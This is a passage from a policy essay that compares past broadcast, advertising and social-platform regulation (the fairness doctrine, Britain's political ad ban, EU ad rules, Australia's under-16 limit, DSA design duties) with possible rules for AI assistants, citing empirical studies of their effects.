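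Later events give some support to the FCC's view. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997 that news and talk formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The doctrine's end can't account for all of this growth, because music listeners were moving to FM and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Much of the new talk radio was also one-sided, so listeners may have heard more about politics but less disagreement on any one station.

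The doctrine was also open to political abuse. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised complaints against right-wing radio stations during the 1964 election, and he linked Cook's complaint to that effort. One organiser told him the aim was to "challenge and harass" the stations until they found such broadcasts too expensive. The rule favoured neither party, but a small station could hardly afford to defend itself against repeated complaints.

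The fairness doctrine was a condition of broadcast licences, and Fox News, which began in 1996, is a cable channel. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that carried it by 2000. People often blame the doctrine's repeal for Fox News, but keeping the doctrine would probably not have prevented this effect unless Congress or the FCC had extended it to cable news.

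### Impartiality in Britain

Britain has kept stricter rules. Since commercial television began there in the 1950s, the law has required it to treat political controversies with "due impartiality", and the BBC follows a similar standard. The regulator Ofcom now enforces the rules. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme about vaccines needn't give half its time to people who believe vaccines are a conspiracy.

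Britain's impartiality rules for broadcasters don't apply to newspapers, which makes newspapers a useful comparison. Before the 1997 election, the *Sun* and several other papers switched their support to Labour. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz followed a group of voters over several years and estimated that the switch persuaded between 10% and 25% of those papers' readers to vote Labour. If a television channel could have persuaded its viewers to a similar extent, the impartiality rules prevented a large one-sided influence. This evidence is indirect, because viewers might have reacted differently from readers.

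Enforcing the rules takes judgement, and courts don't always agree with the regulator. In 2024 Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 over a programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered an audience's questions with too little challenge. The next year the High Court overturned two other Ofcom decisions against the channel. Broadcasters can at least contest a decision in public, using a recording that everyone can watch.

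### The industry's own Television Code

American broadcasters also wrote rules for themselves. From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters, their trade body, ran a Television Code that covered decency, religion, family life and the amount of advertising. Stations were not supposed to treat divorce casually or present it as a solution to marital problems. Stations that signed the code could show a seal of good practice on screen, and the worst penalty for breaking it was losing the seal.

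The code shaped programmes, but it didn't stop the changes in family life that it was partly meant to resist. The American divorce rate roughly doubled between 1965 and 1980. It might have risen even faster without the code, but television was clearly not the only influence on how people thought about marriage.

The code wasn't entirely voluntary either. In 1975, after pressure from the FCC's chairman, broadcasters added a rule that reserved the early evening for family programmes. A federal judge found that this pressure violated the First Amendment, but an appeals court later set the judgment aside because it thought the FCC should have considered the case first.

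Competition law ended the code. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code's limits on advertising kept ad prices high by restricting supply. A judge ruled against one of the limits in 1982, and the broadcasters soon abandoned the whole code. AI companies that agreed with each other to make their assistants less engaging could face a similar lawsuit.

### What carries over to AI assistants

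Developers need no frequency or broadcast licence to offer an AI assistant, and an assistant can reach a whole country in a day. Governments can still put pressure on the few companies that run the most popular assistants, but they would usually be restricting something people already use. South Africa's commission worried about video cassettes, and open-weight models are far easier to copy. The reasoning in *Red Lion* doesn't transfer well either, because it depended on frequencies being scarce.

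Balance rules would be harder to apply to AI assistants than to broadcasters, partly because outsiders can't see a private chat and reply to it. Broadcasting regulators can also usually tell what the sides are, since parties and campaigners put them forward. But if a woman asks an assistant whether to move her father into a care home, no party or campaigner represents the other side.

Television's effect on newspapers is a more useful precedent. If the main danger is that assistants replace local reporting without producing any, a government could pay for reporting or require developers to pay for the articles their assistants use. Under either policy, officials would not have to decide what an assistant says about politics. The experience of Canada's private stations suggests that people can switch to a new medium without losing interest in elections, as long as somebody still covers their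 area.

The FCC also used the freeze to reserve channels for education, which would have been much harder once commercial stations occupied them. A government that paused a new AI feature, such as an assistant that starts conversations about a user's personal life, could similarly use the time to arrange access for outside researchers. Without such a plan, the pause might only postpone the feature's effects.

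Companies or regulators could also deliberately recreate the division into early and late areas. For example, a developer could release that feature in a randomly chosen half of the American states a year before the rest, and researchers could survey people in both halves. Choosing the states at random would avoid favouring any opinion. But people in the late states would still hear from friends in the early ones, so the survey would understate the feature's effect. A year might also be too short. Television lowered midterm turnout by only about 0.2 percentage points a year, and a survey of several thousand people would almost certainly miss a change that small.

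## What rules on advertising and social platforms achieved

Governments could decide when television arrived because they allocated the broadcast frequencies. They had no such control over advertising or social platforms, and mostly regulated them once they had reached millions of people and companies depended on the income, as is now the case with AI assistants.

### The American ban on cigarette commercials

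In 1967 the FCC applied its fairness doctrine to smoking. Stations that showed cigarette commercials had to show antismoking messages too, about one for every three commercials according to Baker's *Tobacco on Television* (2004). Congress then banned the commercials altogether, in a law that President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* explains that Congress delayed the start until 2 January 1971 to accommodate certain televised events. Those were the New Year's Day football games, during which the cigarette companies ran their last commercials.

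Cigarette sales rose in 1971, the year the US ban on television and radio cigarette advertising took effect. Americans smoked a record 529 billion cigarettes that year, 1.5% more than in 1970, according to a Business Week projection reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The population grew by more than 1%, so the average person smoked hardly more than before, but the ban didn't bring the quick fall its supporters expected.

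The political scientist Gideon Doron pointed out that consumption had been declining before the ban, and argued that the ban suited the tobacco industry. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to balance them with antismoking messages. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that tobacco companies moved their advertising spending to print, and that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971. That would make sense if the commercials had mostly persuaded smokers to switch brands.

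Broader advertising bans seem to have worked better. *Tobacco Advertising*, an economic study that used international data, estimated that a comprehensive set of bans can cut tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set has little or no effect. A comprehensive set stops companies from moving their advertising money from a banned medium, such as television, to one that is still allowed, such as billboards.

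### Britain's ban on political commercials

Britain's Parliament banned political commercials on television in 1954, before anyone had built a business on them, in the same law that created commercial television. The ban now covers radio too. It applies to any advertisement with a political aim and to every advertisement from a body whose aims are mainly political. Parties get free broadcasts instead.

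Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to air a television commercial in which a girl played a caged primate while a voice described how people mistreat primates. The body that cleared commercials rejected it, and the group eventually took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Animal Defenders International v. The United Kingdom* (2013), the judges upheld Britain's ban on political commercials by nine votes to eight. O Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, notes that the majority departed substantially from the court's earlier decisions on political advertising.

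The majority accepted that Britain was trying to keep broadcasting impartial and to stop rich groups from buying influence. It thought television still had a more immediate and powerful effect than the internet. It also worried that if the law let campaign groups advertise, a wealthy company could set up its own, and officials would have to decide case by case which groups were genuine. Animal Defenders could still make its argument in newspapers, online and in discussion programmes.

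The dissenting judges thought that a parliament's careful debate couldn't by itself make a restriction necessary. The group was small and was speaking on a matter of public interest, and nobody suggested that it was about to buy large amounts of airtime. Some judges also doubted that television was still so special, since people were starting to get as much from the internet.

A blanket ban leaves officials few decisions that they could bend in their own favour, but it also silences groups that pose no danger. Anyone who wants rules on political persuasion by AI assistants but doesn't trust the government to apply them case by case faces the same trade-off.

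### How much political advertisements move votes

The value of such a ban depends on what effect the advertisements would have had. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then asked them about the candidates.

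Across 59 comparisons, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They found little evidence that effects were much larger for particular kinds of people or advertisements. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest effect in the intended direction as 0.43 points, and a result that large can easily occur by chance among 59 comparisons.

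But voters see the same candidate's advertisements many times. In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) studied the effect of this repeated exposure in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. American campaigns buy television time by media market, a group of counties around a large city. Fayette and Shelby, neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with about 22,000 people each, belong to different markets, so their residents saw different numbers of advertisements for reasons that had little to do with either county. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared many such pairs.

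Where the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap in vote shares moved about half a percentage point in the first candidate's favour. Overall turnout hardly changed. Much of the effect seems to have come from advertisements bringing out one side's supporters more than the other's, so they may have changed few minds. In an earlier Texas experiment, an advertising campaign had a sizeable effect on opinion that almost disappeared within two weeks.

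If British voters responded similarly, the ban has prevented shifts of perhaps half a point where one side could heavily outspend the other. Such shifts could decide a few seats (Labour won Hendon by 15 votes in 2024) but would do little to change what people value. The stronger reason for the ban is probably fairness. Hewitt et al. (2024) found that campaigns can use experiments to pick their most persuasive advertisements, and that this mainly benefits campaigns that can afford to show those advertisements widely.

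AI conversations appear to have a far larger effect per contact. Velez and colleagues' overt conversation about a basic income moved people about ten times as far as one of these advertisements, also on a five-point scale. Some of the difference is because people have firmer views about presidential candidates than about a basic income. Television advertisements also reach people who never asked for them, whereas people mostly have to start the conversation with an assistant.

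### Europe's transparency rules and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Union chose disclosure over a ban. Since 10 October 2025, anyone who publishes a political advertisement in the EU has had to label it and state who paid, how much it cost and which audience it targets, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The law defines political advertising broadly and sets conditions on the use of personal data for targeting, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). Companies that break it can be fined up to 6% of their annual turnover.

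An EU law meant to make political advertising visible largely ended it on the platforms where it had been easiest to see, because the largest sellers decided to leave the market. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social-issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. It already published who paid for the political advertisements it carried, and it objected most to the limits on targeting.

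Hungary's election in April 2026 was an early test. Until the withdrawal, the government's side bought most of the advertising. Political Capital's *The Houdini Ads* (2025) reports that government agencies, Fidesz politicians and allied groups paid for 87% of the roughly €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta advertisements in Hungary in the first nine months of 2025. Their share came to about €1 million a month.

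Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring report by a civil liberties group, concludes that the withdrawal moved paid influence into less visible forms without reducing attempts to influence voters. One pro-government movement launched 183 political advertisements on Meta's services after the ban. Meta later classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences, and the movement resubmitted some with small changes. A Facebook profile that used a Russian businessman's photograph spent about €5,000 within days on at least 34 advertisements. Liberties says at least 6.8 million users saw them, but that figure probably counts some users more than once, since Hungary has fewer than 10 million people.

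These sums are small by earlier standards. The movement spent at least €200,000 in under six months, or roughly €35,000 a month. Other networks may have spent far more undetected, but total spending could still have fallen substantially. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, reported that journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz thought the shutdown had done more good than harm.

Researchers lost evidence when Google removed its archive of political advertisements in the EU, and outsiders could no longer check who had paid for which ads. Hungary had not named an authority to enforce the EU's law on political advertising, and the European Commission launched only a pilot version of its own archive in October 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

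In Germany the withdrawal hurt different parties than in Hungary. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation*, by Who Targets Me, which tracks political advertising, reports that parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me argues that the withdrawal helped the AfD because the party reaches voters through influencers and algorithmic feeds, which the law did not regulate. The effect was probably small, since advertisements have little influence on votes. But although the rule treated every party alike, it took most from those that had been buying advertisements, which were the government's side in Hungary and the centre in Germany.

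### Leaving Facebook and changing the feed

Social platforms grew for years with few rules specific to them, so most of the evidence on their effects comes from studies that took the platforms away from existing users. Before the 2018 midterms, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and compared them with users who stayed on. Those who left gained about an hour of free time a day. They became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and their views on policy became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations, but they also knew less about the news.

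A much larger study of the 2020 election, run with Meta, found smaller effects. It randomly assigned some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The effects on polarization, turnout and views of the candidates were all close to zero. This result deserves more weight because the study was larger, but 2020 was an unusually intense election, and people who left Facebook still heard about it from other sources.

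In another part of the 2020 project, researchers left people on the platforms but replaced the algorithm's selection with posts in chronological order. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little political effect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. About three-quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so some were switching the algorithm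 on and others were switching it off.

Switching on the algorithm moved people to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than users who stayed on the chronological feed to share Republicans' policy priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They moved by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policies and current events, more than three times the effect of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot on its one subject. The algorithm didn't significantly change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

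Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had introduced people to conservative activists, and those who chose to follow them kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. This would also explain the null result from 2020, when nearly everyone had already spent years with an algorithm.

The two groups contained different kinds of people, which might explain the difference. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority, and they may have been easier to influence for some unrelated reason. Only about 1,200 of them finished the study. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a group of newcomers, then switch it off for half of them.

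Feeds can also reduce polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, four designed to reduce polarization and one to increase people's knowledge of the news. Polarization fell, and the researchers found that this didn't require losing engagement. A platform can therefore influence political attitudes in a direction many people would welcome, but someone still has to choose that direction.

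### Australia's minimum age

Since December 2025, Australia has required services including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, X and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Platforms estimate ages by methods such as asking for a birth date or analysing a photo.

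In January 2026 the Australian government said the platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. The country has only about a million people aged 13 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably duplicates, disused or owned by younger children. The count shows that companies acted, but it is a poor measure of how many teenagers left.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before Australia's law took effect and again three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check. Between 15% and 19% said they used a fake account, and 9% to 29% had used someone else's.

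Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the law may have reduced it more than the raw figures show, but the study had too few participants to be sure.

Another study in July found similar results. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, with significant drops on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. About one in five account holders had therefore lost or given up their accounts, while many children went on watching without one, which the law permits. Without an account, a child can't follow anyone or build up a personal history in the same way. If follow lists make an algorithm's influence last, as the X experiment suggests, losing an account could matter even for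 children who keep watching.

Children don't seem to have replaced social media with chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

Ministers defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Some teenagers drink anyway, but few people conclude that shops should be allowed to sell them alcohol. The comparison is partly fair. A drinking age also changes what parents regard as normal, and that takes longer than three months. So far, researchers have reported mostly on whether teenagers have accounts and how many hours they spend on them, and nobody has shown that the law changed what teenagers believe or care about. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and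 Turkey have moved towards similar laws without that evidence.

### Europe's duties on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves adults free to use any platform and puts duties on the companies. The heaviest duties apply to services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires the companies running these services to assess their systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate, children and mental health, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Outside auditors check their work, approved researchers can request data, and users must be able to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling.

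The company picks the remedy first, so officials don't have to design a feed. The Commission can then decide that the remedy was inadequate, and it has started to do so.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Digital Services Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that endless new videos put people into "autopilot mode". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the fine could reach about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings entirely meritless.

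In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). On 6 November it made a third finding, about TikTok's recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed shows.

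None of these announcements was a final decision. A company can see the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission rules, and it can then go to court. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers, which are easier to prove than a harmful design. The design duties may be powerful, but nobody can yet measure what they have done for users.

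Enforcement is also weak against campaigns spread across many accounts. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) found that platforms dealt with individual reported posts but missed patterns across accounts. It called for investigations under Articles 34 and 35.

### What it costs to act late

Britain's ban on political commercials is the clearest example among these cases of a rule made early. When Parliament passed it, no broadcaster earned money from such commercials and no party relied on them. The ban has lasted seventy years. The EU regulated a market that already existed, and the main sellers had left it within days of the deadline. Britain may have been readier to accept such a rule, but Parliament also had fewer people to persuade.

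When rules come late, people have also already formed habits. Half of the Australian children in the July study had accounts before the age limit began, and they could borrow accounts from friends and relatives. TikTok had been in Europe for more than five years when the Commission opened its case in February 2024. The first finding on addictive design came two years later, when a child who had joined at 13 in 2018 was already an adult.

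The X experiment also suggests that removing a cause may not undo its effect. If an assistant recommends a newsletter, a church or a circle of friends, its influence can continue through them after the company has retrained the assistant. A regulator who waited for proof of harm before ordering a change might be too late to help people who had already followed the recommendation.

Yet regulators who act early have to guess, which was Thierer's objection to rules made in advance. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, and the best experiment on its political effects appeared ten years later. In between, the 2020 studies suggested that such feeds had almost no political effect. A legislature that acted in 2016 might have banned the wrong feature or written its own preferred ranking into law.

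Twitter itself took a more useful step in 2016 by keeping the chronological feed for a randomly chosen group, which came to include nearly two million active accounts. Researchers later used this group to show that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians' posts in most of the countries they studied. Their study measured only what people saw, so Twitter missed the chance to learn how the algorithm affected opinion. Still, keeping a comparison group from the start takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a later rule.

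### Which tools could apply to assistants

Each of these rules has a plausible counterpart for AI assistants, though they would affect different parts of the pace.

| Tool | Precedent | What it could change for assistants | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by format | British political commercials | Exposure to paid political messages in chats | Money moves to products outside the ban |
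| Age limit | Australia | Adoption by children, and how much an assistant can remember about them | Borrowed accounts and use without logging in |
| Disclosure | EU political advertising | Effect per conversation, if users learn the purpose | Companies may drop the feature |
| Design duties | Digital Services Act | Length of chats, unprompted topics, use of memory | Years of enforcement |
| Researcher access | Digital Services Act | Nothing directly, but it can show whether the other tools work | Privacy |

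A ban by format would be easiest to write for paid political messages. Several large developers say they already keep political advertisements out of their assistants, so a law passed now would meet less resistance than one passed after campaigns came to depend on such advertisements. It would need to cover AI search summaries and writing tools as well as chatbots, or it would repeat the mistake of the cigarette ban. It also shouldn't remove opposing arguments along with the advertisements. A law that stopped assistants from discussing elections at all would also stop them from correcting a false rumour about a polling station.

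An age limit would have a modest effect on the overall pace. If children under 16 made up a tenth of an assistant's users and a limit removed a fifth of their accounts, as in Australia, adoption would fall by 2%. The effect could be greater in the long run if people form their core values young. But children could still use an assistant without an account wherever the company allows it. They would mainly lose its memory of them, and memory made little difference to adults in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study.

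Companies may respond to disclosure rules by withdrawing from political topics. A developer that had to report every political conversation might instruct its assistant to refuse political questions. That would slow political persuasion far more than disclosure itself, but it would also leave voters without help on obscure races, where they most want it. A narrower rule would apply only when somebody pays for an assistant to take a side or instructs it to. The rule would not cover an assistant that answers a voter's question in good faith, so the developer would have less reason to refuse such questions.

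Design duties are the most flexible of these tools. A duty could require a developer to test whether its assistant raises political subjects unprompted, prolongs conversations or gives distressed users more and more of what distresses them, but let the developer choose the remedy. This flexibility invites political misuse when a duty relies on a phrase as vague as "risks to public debate", unless it covers only content-neutral features such as memory, notifications and message length. In Europe, much depends on whether the Commission designates an assistant as a platform or a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold, but lawmakers wrote the Act with feeds and search results in mind, not private conversations.

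Researcher access would be the least burdensome measure and is the easiest to justify in advance. Gauthier and colleagues could study X only because users could switch between two feeds, and the Princeton group used ChatGPT's memory switch in much the same way. A law requiring such switches would give users a choice and let outsiders run experiments without the company's permission. Access to conversations is harder to arrange because people tell assistants things they would never post on X. Researchers could recruit volunteers to share their chats and answer surveys, while the developer supplies only totals for everyone else.
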